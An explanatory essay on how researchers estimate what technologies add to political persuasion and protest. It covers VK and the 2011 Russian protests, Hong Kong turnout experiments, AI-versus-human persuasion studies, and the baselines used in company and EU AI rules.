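# Measuring what a technology adds to political persuasion and unrest: from social media to AI

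## The problem: technology and unrest often rise together

Economists and political scientists have spent about two decades trying to measure how much communication technologies add to political persuasion and unrest. They have studied mobile phones, social media and internet shutdowns, and are now studying AI. They want to measure a technology's marginal contribution, or uplift, which is the difference between what happens with the technology and what would have happened with the next best alternative. If 1,000 people march in a city where everyone uses a social network, and 900 of them would have marched without it after hearing about the march by phone or leaflet, the network's uplift is 100 marchers.

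Russia in December 2011 shows why that number is hard to get. The country held parliamentary elections on December 4, and voters and independent observers reported fraud, mostly in favor of the ruling party, United Russia. Videos of ballot stuffing spread online while most traditional media ignored the subject. On December 5, five to six thousand people rallied in central Moscow. On December 10, nearly 100,000 rallied there, and protesters came out in dozens of other cities.

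VK, a social network much like Facebook, had the largest daily audience of any network in Russia during the protests of 2011 and 2012. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) compared press reports of protests in 625 cities outside Moscow and St. Petersburg with the number of VK users in each. Cities with more users were more likely to have a protest. Of the 133 cities that had protests, 87 had VK groups or events that activists had created to organize protests. (The paper counts all 133 in the first weekend, but its data for that weekend show protests in 13.4 percent of cities, or about 84. Enikolopov's policy brief, *Does Social Media Promote Protests?*, gives 133 as the total from December 2011 to May 2012.) In an online survey of protesters, 67 percent had learned about the upcoming protests from VK.

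All of this could be true whether VK caused many of the protests or none. In a country where half the population was online, many of the 67 percent would have heard the news from a friend or another website even without VK.

### The history nobody sees

To know what VK added, a researcher would need to compare December 2011 as it happened with December 2011 in a Russia that was identical except that VK did not exist or was smaller. The second history is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the technology had been absent or different.

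The statistician Paul Holland put the difficulty in a form that researchers still use. In the notation of Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, *u* is a unit, such as a person or a city, *t* is the treatment and *c* is the alternative. Y(u, t) is the outcome for that unit under the treatment and Y(u, c) is the outcome for the same unit under the alternative. The effect of the treatment on the unit is

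Y(u, t) − Y(u, c).

Nobody can observe both terms for the same unit, which Holland called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. The definition also makes every effect relative to some *c*, so the effect of VK compared with no social network is a separate quantity from its effect compared with Facebook.

A person who flicks a light switch on and off is confident of having seen both outcomes, because the room stays the same in between. A city does not return to its earlier state after a protest, so researchers instead estimate an average effect over many units. This is the average outcome under *t* minus the average outcome under *c*, with each average taken from a different group of units. The method works only if the groups are similar enough for each to show what would have happened to the other under the opposite condition. Cities with many VK users were probably not that similar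 to cities with few.

### Why the raw comparison misleads

Suppose a country has 100 young cities, full of students with grievances, and 100 older ones. After a disputed election, protests break out in half of the young cities and a tenth of the older ones. A social network is popular in 80 of the young cities and only 20 of the older ones, but it has no effect on anybody.

| | Many users | Few users |
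|---|---|---|
| Young cities with a protest | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Older cities with a protest | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All cities with a protest | 42 of 100 (42%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

In this example, cities with many users protest more than twice as often, although the network has no effect. This is confounding, where a third factor, here the kind of city, raises both the use of the technology and the outcome. Comparing cities within each row removes the apparent effect because the table records which cities are young. Enikolopov and colleagues made similar adjustments for population, age, education, wages, internet access and other factors. But censuses don't measure discontent, and an unmeasured factor can bias the comparison in either direction. If richer people were more likely to join VK and less likely to march, the raw comparison would understate VK's effect.

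Reverse causation is a separate problem, because the outcome may drive the use of the technology. People who hear that a protest is coming open accounts to follow it, and protesters post pictures afterwards. A count of users of the Russian social network VK in January 2012 would have found more of them in the cities that protested in December 2011, even if VK had brought nobody out. Wolfsfeld, Segev and Sheafer argue in *Social Media and the Arab Spring* that a large increase in the use of new media is much more likely to follow a large amount of protest than to precede it. Enikolopov and colleagues counted VK users who were online between June 21 and July 7, 2011, before the election campaign began, so the December protests could not have inflated their count. The early count does not remove confounding, however, because cities that were discontented in December may already have been discontented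 in June.

### Changing minds and getting people out

A technology can increase protest by persuading people or by mobilizing them. Persuasion changes what people think or whom they support, while mobilization gets them to act, often on views they already hold.

Suppose 1,000 people in a city are angry at the government and one in ten of them will march, making a crowd of 100. If a network spreads news of corruption and the number of angry people grows to 1,500, the crowd grows to 150. The crowd also grows to 150 if the network changes nobody's opinion but tells people where and when to meet, and 15 percent of the original 1,000 turn up. Telling these two cases apart requires measuring opinion separately from turnout.

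Mobilization matters in the study of protest because of the collective action problem, which the economist Mancur Olson made famous in 1965. People who share a goal may still fail to act together, because each gains from success whether or not they helped. Suppose a successful protest would be worth $1,000 to every resident, and one extra marcher raises the chance of success by one in 10,000. Marching then adds only ten cents to that person's expected benefit, but it takes an afternoon and could lead to arrest, so many residents who want change may stay home.

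Enikolopov and colleagues distinguish an information channel, which makes more people dissatisfied, from a coordination channel, which makes dissatisfied people more likely to protest. They attribute VK's effect mainly to coordination because they estimate that VK increased support for the government before the election. They acknowledge that news of the fraud, which broke only after the vote, might have turned opinion against the government.

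Telling people about a protest does not always help it. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) asked more than 1,200 university students in Hong Kong how many of their classmates planned to join the July 1 march, a yearly protest against the territory's authoritarian drift. The day before the march, they told a random subset the true figure. Students who had guessed too low raised their expectations and became less likely to go, while those who had guessed too high became more likely to go. This is the free-riding Olson described, although Cantoni and colleagues suspect that it is strongest in long-running movements under governments that tolerate protest, and that a one-off uprising against a dictator could show the opposite pattern.

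A second experiment at the same university mobilized students with almost no persuasion. In *Persistent Political Engagement* (2020), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues offered a random group of students HK$350 (about US$45) to spend five minutes helping to estimate the crowd size at the 2017 march. The offer raised turnout by about 10 percentage points. Students who received it were also about 5 points more likely to march in 2018, when nobody paid them. Their political beliefs and preferences barely changed in the weeks after the first march, and a year later the researchers detected no difference between them and the other students.

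### When an effect is a harm

Protest and persuasion are often legitimate, so a measured increase in either is not necessarily bad. In 2003 an estimated half a million people joined the July 1 march in Hong Kong against a national security bill, and the government later withdrew the bill. Campaigns, charities and newspapers routinely try to change people's minds.

Political persuasion or unrest is a harm when it involves violence, deception or covert steering. Violence is the clearest case. Deception includes invented facts and fake accounts that pass for ordinary citizens. In covert steering, a foreign government or a company directs a campaign and hides its part in it, so the audience cannot take the sponsor's interest into account. A loud, one-sided campaign that is openly sponsored does not fall into any of these categories.

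The same feature of a technology can serve either kind of use. A later chapter by the three economists who studied VK, also titled *Social media and protest participation*, warns that easier coordination may also bring more extremism and hate crime, and that automated or impersonated accounts let someone manipulate what real users see. One movement can also include both peaceful and violent events. The Russian demonstrations were peaceful until May 6, 2012, when a Moscow rally ended in serious clashes with the police. A study that counts only "protests" will treat that rally the same as the peaceful ones, so measuring harm requires counting violent events separately.

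### The tools and the units

A randomized experiment is the cleanest way to estimate the missing counterfactual. Assigning the treatment at random means the two groups differ only by chance in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. In Russia in 2011, researchers sent independent election observers to randomly chosen polling stations. United Russia received 36 percent of the vote on average at those stations and 47 percent elsewhere. Because the choice of stations was random, the gap is good evidence of how much fraud an observer prevented.

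Subtracting one percentage from the other gives a gap of 11 percentage points. This is a fall of 23 percent, because 11 is 23 percent of 47. Confusing the two measures can greatly change a finding. In the abstract of their VK paper, Enikolopov and colleagues write that 10 percent more users raised the probability of a protest "by 4.6%", but in the text they write 4.6 percentage points, which matches their calculation. Protests occurred in 13.4 percent of cities, so a 4.6 percent increase would add 0.6 points, while a 4.6-point increase would raise the probability by about a third.

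Random assignment rarely controls what people do. Some students in Hong Kong ignored the offer of money, and some would have marched without it. The intent-to-treat effect is the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not the person received it. By this measure, the offer raised turnout by 10 points in 2017 and 5 points in 2018. The complier effect is the effect on those who received the treatment because they were assigned to it. Here the treatment is marching in 2017, and the compliers are the roughly 10 in every 100 students with the offer who marched that year because of it. About 5 extra students in every 100 marched in 2018. If the offer affected the second march only by getting students to the first, then marching once caused about half of those 10 to march again. Bursztyn and colleagues found the lasting effect mainly in groups where at least half of the students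 in the study had the offer, so this estimate describes people who marched when many classmates did too, and may not hold for someone who goes alone.

Researchers cannot randomly assign a social network to cities, so they look for natural experiments, in which events outside their control expose some people or places to a technology almost at random. One way to use such an event is as an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the outcome only by changing exposure to the technology. Suppose that, because of where a cable happened to be laid, 60 percent of residents in some towns use a network, against 40 percent in otherwise similar towns, and that protests occur in 14 percent of the first group of towns and 10 percent of the second. The cable raised use by 20 percentage points and the chance of a protest by 4, so each extra point of use added 0.2 points to the chance of a protest. But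 if the cable also brought news sites and email, the calculation wrongly attributes their effects to the network. As their instrument, Enikolopov and colleagues used the home towns of students who happened to attend university with VK's founder.

A natural experiment measures an effect only for the people whose behavior it changed. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) illustrates this with American schooling. Men born in the 1930s earned 7 percent more for each additional year of education. Pupils born early in the year could legally leave school with less education, and a comparison by quarter of birth put the effect of a year at 9 percent. That estimate applies to people who would leave school as soon as the law let them, not to those who would have gone to university anyway.

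Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in exposed places with the change in less exposed places. Suppose mobile internet reaches one region, where protests rise from 2 a year to 7, while protests in a neighboring region without it rise from 3 to 6. The increases are 5 and 3, so the estimated effect of mobile internet is 2 extra protests a year. This assumes that protests would have risen by the same amount in both regions without mobile internet. David Card and Alan Krueger made the method famous by comparing fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05, with those in neighboring Pennsylvania, which did not. They found no loss of jobs in New Jersey's restaurants. The method also suits internet shutdowns that a government imposes in some regions and not in others.

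Studies of persuasion often report results in standard deviations because they measure opinions on different scales, such as 100 points or 7 points. A standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the average. If five people rate a policy at 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, the average is 50 and the standard deviation is about 14, so a message that raises everyone's rating by 1.4 points has an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. In a more divided group with a standard deviation of 28, the same 1.4-point rise would be an effect of 0.05 standard deviations.

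## Choosing what to compare the technology with

A chatbot can look highly persuasive or no better than the tools campaigns already use, depending on what the people in the comparison group did instead. In Holland's notation every effect depends on the alternative *c*, so "the effect of AI" on political opinion has no single value until a researcher names that alternative, called the baseline. Medical researchers usually test a new drug against the existing treatment, because patients would otherwise have received it and a drug that beats a placebo may do no better. Ben Tappin similarly argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that no baseline is correct for every purpose, but that anyone who wants to know what chatbots do to society should compare them with whatever people would have been doing otherwise.

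Persuasion researchers choose among several baselines. The simplest is no message, and comparing against it measures the effect of the whole persuasion attempt. Using an unrelated conversation instead also removes any effect of chatting with a friendly partner for a quarter of an hour. A campaign that already buys advertisements needs to know how much better a chatbot does than an advertisement, and one that already has volunteers or professional canvassers needs to compare the chatbot with them.

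Without a chatbot, a citizen looking up a political question would often use an older digital tool, such as a search engine. In experiments that Tappin reviews, people who explored US crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who looked nothing up, but did no better than people who searched the internet themselves.

### One set of chatbots, several human rivals

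Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several of these baselines. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments in which 6,923 online participants held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then matched the participant at random with an AI trying to change their mind, a human trying to do the same, or an AI chatting about a non-political topic. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. After a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, they rated the proposal again.

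The human persuaders included 132 lay people recruited online, 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy proposals and did about eight hours of paid research. The best persuader among them won £1,000.

| AI compared with | Effect of that alternative (points, against the neutral chat) | AI's lead over it (points) |
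|---|---|---|
| Neutral chat | 0 | 12.9 |
| Lay people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 12.9 in the top row follows from the rows below it. Lay people moved opinion 4.7 points further than the neutral chat did, and AI moved it 8.2 points further than lay people did, for a total of 12.9. The debaters' row gives the same total (8.3 + 4.6), and the other two rows differ only by rounding.

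How much a campaign gains from AI depends on what it would otherwise have done. It gains about 12.9 points by using AI to talk with someone who would otherwise have heard nothing, 8.2 by using it in place of untrained volunteers, and 4.6 by using it in place of debating champions it could have hired. A journalist could accurately report any of the three as the effect of AI.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap between AI and the debaters. They gave 43 returning debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They also created a slowed-down AI. The ordinary version wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the slowed version wrote about 55 words and took 92 seconds, much like a debater. The slowed AI's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95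 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. At full speed, AI still led them by 4.1 points. (These two figures come from a statistical model that estimates AI's effect separately in each study and puts its lead over uncoached debaters at 6.0 points, so they do not belong in the table.)

The result of 0.0 shows that the AI argued no better than a well-trained person at the same length and pace. Its advantage came from saying more, with about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. The full-speed comparison, rather than the slowed one, is relevant for estimating what AI would add to a real campaign, because no campaign would slow its chatbot down.

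The choice of baseline still mattered months later, when the effects had mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again after five to ten months. Compared with the neutral chat, AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead over humans had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5, but it now made up most of AI's remaining effect.

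The fourth experiment measured behavior. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. After a conversation with a canvasser or an AI, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as more than three times as effective, which is the ratio of the two increases. About four and a half months later, when participants received a new bonus, neither the AI nor the canvasser conversations had a detectable effect on giving.

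The canvassers in this test typed their messages, whereas canvassers usually talk to people face to face. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that humans may be more or less persuasive in speech or in person. The 14.7 points therefore measure AI against canvassers in a chat window. A charity deciding whether to replace its street canvassers with AI would need an experiment that compares AI with face-to-face canvassing.

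### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Few campaigns can send a debating champion to every voter, but many buy advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used that baseline. In August 2025 they asked Americans whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college tuition that states charge their residents. Some participants watched a video unrelated to politics, some watched a 30-to-60-second advertisement arguing in favor, and some discussed the issue with one of four AI models arguing the same side. Compared with the unrelated video, the advertisement raised the share who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. The chatbots' uplift over the advertisement was 6.8 points. (These are shares of people who support a policy, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues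 measured average movement on a 100-point scale, so the 20.3 and the 12.9 are not comparable.)

The same experiment also covered raising the federal minimum wage to $15, but a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the advertisement. Chen and colleagues instead used an earlier experiment of theirs, in which an advertisement against the increase had moved opinion by 9.7 points. Because the participants in that experiment differed somewhat from the new ones, the researchers reweighted the old data to match, which reduced the advertisement's estimated effect to 5.9 points. The chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points, so their lead was 7.7 points with the adjustment and would have been 3.9 without it. The immigration result is stronger evidence because the advertisement and the chatbots were tested on the same randomly divided group of people.

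Measurements of AI's lead also go out of date as models improve. The earlier experiment, which used an older Claude model, found no significant difference between AI and advertisements. AI has also gained on human experts. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025) reports an experiment with 4,955 people in which GPT-4's written messages rivaled those of human persuasion experts and beat them on some issues. By 2026, the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested were more persuasive than the experts in their study on all ten issues.

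Tappin expects that far fewer people would hold a conversation like those Chen and colleagues studied than would watch a short advertisement. Chen and colleagues paid their participants, whose conversations typically ran to seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot. Based on the immigration figures, the chatbot would have to reach about two-thirds as many people as the advertisement to change as many minds (13.5 divided by 20.3). This does not account for the cost per persuaded voter.

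### What the new tool replaces

Outside an experiment, nobody assigns the alternative. Some people who talk to a campaign's chatbot would otherwise have heard nothing, while others would have met a volunteer or seen an advertisement. When the new technology takes the place of an activity that would have had an effect of its own, that is displacement, and the technology's uplift is an average over everything it displaces:

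uplift = Σ s(k) × [E(AI) − E(k)],

where s(k) is the share of users whose alternative would have been k, and E is the effect of each option against no persuasion.

Suppose a campaign's chatbot reaches 100 people. Without it, 50 would have heard nothing, 30 would have exchanged messages with a volunteer as persuasive as the lay people in the Hackenburg experiment, and 20 with someone as persuasive as its debaters. The uplift is then 0.5 × 12.9 + 0.3 × 8.2 + 0.2 × 4.6, or about 9.8 points. If all 100 would have exchanged messages with someone as persuasive as the debaters, the same chatbot's uplift is 4.6 points. The uplift is negative if the chatbot replaces something that works better.

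Hackenburg and colleagues list the shares in this formula among the open questions for researchers. Tappin suggests borrowing methods from research on what social media replaced, such as time-use diaries, records of online activity, and experiments that ask people to give up a service for a while. For AI, browsing records already show that people click through to source websites less often when an AI summary appears above the links. But such records miss what people do offline, and surveys depend on people remembering or predicting their own behavior accurately.

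Displacement affects what kind of influence a technology adds, as well as how much. If a chatbot makes false claims, the harm depends partly on how truthful the persuasion it replaced was. Tappin notes that political advertisements are often full of spin and selective facts. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims made in their study's conversations and found that some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

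### Access for one side or for everyone

A study in which only one side gains AI may be a poor guide to a world in which both sides have it. Suppose two campaigns on opposite sides of a policy each pay elite debaters to chat with the same undecided voters. Each moves opinion 8.3 points in its own direction, so if the effects simply add up, they cancel out. If one campaign switches to AI, its effect rises to 12.9 points and opinion moves 4.6 points its way. If the other campaign then switches too, opinion returns to where it started. Each campaign is still 4.6 points better off using AI, whatever its rival does.

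Equal access would not make AI politically neutral, however. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI companies could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue. They also think cheap persuasion might help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals, so wider access could change who takes part as well as who wins.

An experiment that gives one person access to a social network can understate the effect of everyone having access. An account is of little use to the only person in town who has one, so giving out a single account would have almost no effect on protest, even if a network used by the whole town would bring out thousands. Widespread use also changes the alternatives to a technology. In Tappin's example, the friend you would have called for a talk may now be busy with a chatbot.

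How long people go without the technology also matters. Researchers often study a technology by taking it away, for instance by paying people to stop using it for a week, but a week without it differs from a life in which it never existed. Someone who leaves a social network for a week keeps the contacts and opinions formed there over ten years, so the estimate may understate the network's effect. That person may also have let a newspaper subscription lapse because of the network. The week then leaves them with less political news than if the network had never existed, which would push the estimate toward overstating the effect.

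Researchers already struggle to find a comparison group of people who have never used a chatbot, according to an article in the science magazine Nautilus. Gilbert, a researcher quoted in the article who studies how people hand mental work over to external aids, considers it unethical to deny people a technology for the length of a long trial.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) builds the choice of baseline into a procedure for judging misuse. It covers open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Developers cannot take such a model back or easily see how people use it. The paper defines marginal risk as the extra risk that open models create beyond existing technology, such as web search, or beyond closed models, which people can reach only through a company's service.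 Other baselines are possible, including hypothetical ones.

Under their framework, an analyst first names the threat and who would carry it out, then describes the risk and the defenses that exist without open models. Next, the analyst presents evidence of what open models add, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties behind the assessment. An example from biology shows why the baseline matters. Open models can produce accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but much of it is already on the internet, so the information alone does not show that the models add risk.

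Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven published studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. One of these, a study of disinformation by Musser (2023), showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. Kapoor and colleagues accepted that evidence but found that it did not establish any marginal risk. Musser had not shown that the cheaper material would persuade anyone or get past existing defenses. Musser also left out the costs of distribution, such as running fake accounts and avoiding moderators, which Kapoor and colleagues think probably outweigh the cost of writing. If writing makes up a tenth of a propagandist's budget, for example, eliminating that cost would cut the budget by only a tenth.

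Kapoor and colleagues stress that a gap in a study's evidence does not make its conclusion wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues have since supplied some of the missing evidence by showing that AI can out-argue skilled people once a conversation begins. They did not test whether a propagandist could get strangers into such conversations, or how platforms would respond.

The comparison can also mislead if the baseline keeps moving. Suppose each of five successive models is 2 points more persuasive than the one before it. A developer who compares each model only with the previous one will report a small marginal risk five times, although the fifth model is 10 points more persuasive than the original baseline. An analyst can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as a human canvasser.

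### Baselines in company and EU rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* listed four risks to track as the company's models improved, and graded each from "low" to "critical". They were persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons such as chemical and biological ones, and the ability of models to act on their own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the list to three areas and dropped persuasion. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Some critics drew attention to the removal (Fortune, 2025). The 2025 framework therefore sets no threshold for persuasion, and so has no baseline for it.

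The EU kept manipulation on its list of risks but did not specify what to compare a model with. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers of the most advanced models comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to assess "harmful manipulation", defined as the strategic distortion of behavior or beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. The definition includes "significantly enhancing capabilities for persuasion, deception, and personalised targeting", but does not specify whose capabilities, or enhanced compared with what. An AI that beats lay people by 8.2 points and debating champions by 4.6 might count as a significant enhancement for a small group of volunteers and a modest one for a well-funded party. The chapter accepts human uplift studies, which compare what people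 can do with and without a model, as a method of evaluation, but leaves the choice of comparison group to the developer.

The code does set an explicit baseline for a different purpose, comparing one model with another. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher than a reference model on tests of relevant capabilities and shows no other sign of materially greater risk. The developer can then skip some requirements, such as giving outside evaluators free access. The reference model must either predate the code or have gone through the full risk assessment itself, which limits the problem of the moving baseline.

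The AI Act contains a counterfactual test. Article 5 bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to make people take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", where this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Tappin found that neither the Act nor its guidelines specifies a baseline for this comparison. A court could ask what the person would have decided without any AI, with a different version of the same AI, or with the other information and company available to them, and its verdict could depend on which it chose. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) makes a related complaint that there is little guidance on the required proof of a direct causal link between the system and the harm. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover. As of mid-2026, Tappin knew of no major enforcement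 case that had settled which comparison to use.

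## Using the uneven spread of a technology

After choosing a baseline, a researcher has to find people who lived under it. Such people often exist because new technologies rarely reach every place at once. Phone companies put up masts in one district years before the next, and a social network can be popular in one city while hardly anyone uses it in another. These differences usually don't isolate the technology's effect, because companies build first where people have money, and money also affects protest. But sometimes the order depends on an accident unrelated to politics.

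Suppose a company sets out to bring mobile internet to 200 similar towns in alphabetical order and goes bankrupt after the first 100. A researcher would first check that the bankruptcy led to a difference in mobile internet use. Perhaps half of the residents in the first 100 towns use it, against 10 percent in the rest, who rely on a rival's patchy network. The researcher would then check that both groups of towns protested equally often before the company started building. Finally, the researcher would compare protests afterwards. If 30 of the first 100 towns hold a protest and 14 of the others do, the gap is 16 percentage points. A town's initial letter does not cause protests, so apart from chance the gap must come from mobile internet.

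Economists call the accident's effect on use the first stage (here 40 points) and its effect on the outcome the reduced form (here 16 points). As in the cable example, dividing the reduced form by the first stage gives the effect of use, here 16 / 40 = 0.4 points in the outcome for each extra point of mobile internet use.

### The founder's fellow students

The VK study relies on chance differences in where a few thousand young Russians chose to go to university. Pavel Durov launched VK in October 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University. He invited students to join through a university forum and approved each account himself until registration opened to the public that November, so the first users were mostly his fellow students. Their friends and relatives at home joined next, and each new member made the network more useful to others in the same town. VK had 100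 million users by November 2010, but it was still more common in the early users' home towns.

Enikolopov and colleagues counted how many students born within two years of Durov each of their 625 cities had sent to the university. That number alone would be a poor instrument, because cities that send many students to a leading university may be richer, better educated or more liberal. They held constant the number of students from the same city who were three to seven years older than Durov and the number who were three to seven years younger. A city's lasting ties to the university should affect all three age groups. The remaining differences between cities are mostly luck, such as whether a city happened to send three students from Durov's age group and one from the others, or the reverse.

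In all but one case, a city sent fewer than 40 students in any age group, so luck could have a large effect on the numbers. Students in Durov's group came from 237 cities, those in the older group from 222 and those in the younger group from 214. A city that ranked high in one group often ranked much lower in another.

The first stage was 0.13, meaning that 10 percent more students in Durov's group went with 1.3 percent more VK users in 2011. The older and younger groups had no statistically significant link with VK use. The reduced form was about 0.06, meaning that 10 percent more students in Durov's group raised the chance of a protest by about 0.6 percentage points. The effect of VK is then

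effect = reduced form / first stage ≈ 0.06 / 0.13 ≈ 0.46.

A 10 percent increase in VK users raised the chance of a protest by about 4.6 percentage points. Under the same model, a city that sent one student in Durov's group instead of none had roughly 10 percent more VK users five years later and was about 4 percentage points more likely to have a protest. In a typical city, with about 14,000 users, 10 percent is more than 1,000 people. The result therefore depends on a long chain of recruitment that started with very few early users.

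By the same method, 10 percent more VK users increased the number of protesters by 19 percent, which is a small increase in absolute terms. The average city had 117,000 people, and 15 percent of them, or about 17,500, used VK, so 10 percent more users means about 1,750 people. In cities with protests, about 0.4 percent of residents took part, or about 470 people, and 19 percent of that is about 90. Every 1,000 extra users therefore brought out about 50 extra protesters.

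These estimates changed as the study developed. In his 2015 policy brief, which used VK's user numbers for November 2011, Enikolopov estimated that 10 percent more users raised the probability of a protest by 3.7 percent and its size by 15 percent.

The instrument also gave an effect eight times as large as an ordinary regression, which compares cities with more and fewer users while adjusting for their recorded characteristics. In the regression, having 10 percent more users was associated with a 0.6-point higher chance of a protest. Enikolopov and colleagues suggest that confounding by income may have hidden part of VK's effect in the regression. Alternatively, the instrument measures the effect only in cities where Durov's fellow students made the most difference to VK's growth, and VK may have mattered more there. The instrument could also be picking up the effect of something besides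 VK.

### Testing the accident

To look for such a flaw, researchers run placebo tests, repeating the calculation on an outcome that the technology cannot have affected. VK did not exist before 2006, so if the home towns of Durov's fellow students predict protests before then, those towns were already more prone to protest. Enikolopov and colleagues found no significant effect on protests in the last years of the Soviet Union (1987 to 1992), labor protests from 1997 to 2002 or protests over social policy in 2005. But some of the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one in 2011.

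They also ran the calculation on 39 voting results from before VK existed. One was significant at the 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce about two. They then tested whether the home cities of people Durov's age who studied at 62 other Russian universities of similar quality also predicted where VK would spread. Only four universities showed a stronger link than Durov's own, and two of those were in St. Petersburg, where students could have heard about VK early from their neighbors.

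These checks make it unlikely that cities with many of Durov's fellow students had always been more political. They cannot rule out a difference that first appeared around 2011, because it would not appear in earlier outcomes.

### Why coordination seemed to matter more than information

The main evidence for coordination is that VK increased support for the government. Estimates from the same instrument imply that 10 percent more users raised United Russia's share of the 2011 vote by about 2.6 percentage points, and that VK also increased support for the government's candidates in the 2008 and 2012 presidential elections. In a poll of 30,669 people in 519 of the cities, taken weeks before the 2011 election, people in cities with more VK users were more likely to give the government the top rating. Among the pre-election VK posts that Enikolopov and colleagues analyzed, most of those about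 politicians were neutral, and often jokes or funny stories.

Two further patterns are consistent with the idea that VK increased protest by helping people coordinate. First, crowds are harder to organize in large cities, so a tool for organizing should help more there. VK's effect on protest did grow with city size, up to about 100,000 residents, while its effect on votes did not. Second, protesters also used Facebook, and although news of the fraud spread on both networks, a VK user could not easily organize a march with friends who were only on Facebook. Among cities of more than 100,000 people with the same total number of users, those where users were more evenly split between the networks had fewer protests. A split that was more even by one standard deviation was associated with 37 percent fewer protesters. This is only a correlation, because the study had no accidental source of variation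 in the split.

One objection is that news of the fraud turned opinion against United Russia after the vote. Enikolopov and colleagues reply that VK still had a positive effect on the party's vote in 2016. That is weak evidence about the mood in December 2011, because the government began to control online content in 2012 and Durov lost control of VK in 2014.

### Fifty-eight wrong coordinates

In *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) report a coding mistake they found while reusing their data for a new project. It had cut short the map coordinates of 58 of the 625 cities, which corrupted two control variables, each city's straight-line distance to Moscow and to St. Petersburg. The distances matter because cities near St. Petersburg send more students there. When the researchers corrected the coordinates and changed nothing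 else, the main result no longer held.

| | Published in 2020 | Correct straight-line distances | Driving distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced form | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| First stage | 0.132 | 0.029 | 0.142 |
| F-statistic of the first stage | 10.97 | 0.70 | 14.41 |
| Effect of VK on the chance of a protest | 0.47 | 2.06 | 0.43 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 0.18 to 1.77 | unbounded | 0.16 to 1.16 |

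The middle column shows why economists worry about weak instruments, meaning accidents that barely change how many people use the technology. The reduced form hardly moved, but the first stage fell by more than three quarters. The estimated effect is the reduced form divided by the first stage, so it becomes huge and unstable when the first stage is close to zero. Taken literally, an effect of 2.06 means that 10 percent more VK users would raise the chance of a protest by about 20 percentage points, when only 13.4 percent of cities had one.

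The F-statistic measures how strong the first stage is relative to its imprecision, and a common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 10. The published figure, 10.97, was just above that. The researchers also report another version, which divides the first-stage estimate by its standard error (the usual measure of an estimate's imprecision) and squares the result. It was 6.6 in the published paper, 0.5 with the correct straight-line distances and 11.0 with driving distances. Because a weak instrument makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable, the researchers used a method that tests many possible effect sizes and keeps those it cannot reject. With the correct straight-line distances, it could not reject any of them.

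Enikolopov and colleagues blame the correlation between the two corrected distances, which is 0.98 because a city far from Moscow is usually far from St. Petersburg too. Separating the effects of two such similar controls is difficult in a regression, and on one attempt their software gave an error message. When they added random noise to one of the distances to weaken the correlation, the F-statistic rose back to between 10 and 12. Using only one of the distances also gave results close to the published ones.

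They preferred to correct this by using driving distances instead, arguing that air travel in Russia was poor at the time, so road distance better reflects how hard it was for a student to reach St. Petersburg. With driving distances, the estimated effect was 0.43, close to the original. At that estimate, 10 percent more users raise the chance of a protest by 4.3 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 11.6) and the number of protesters by about 18 percent.

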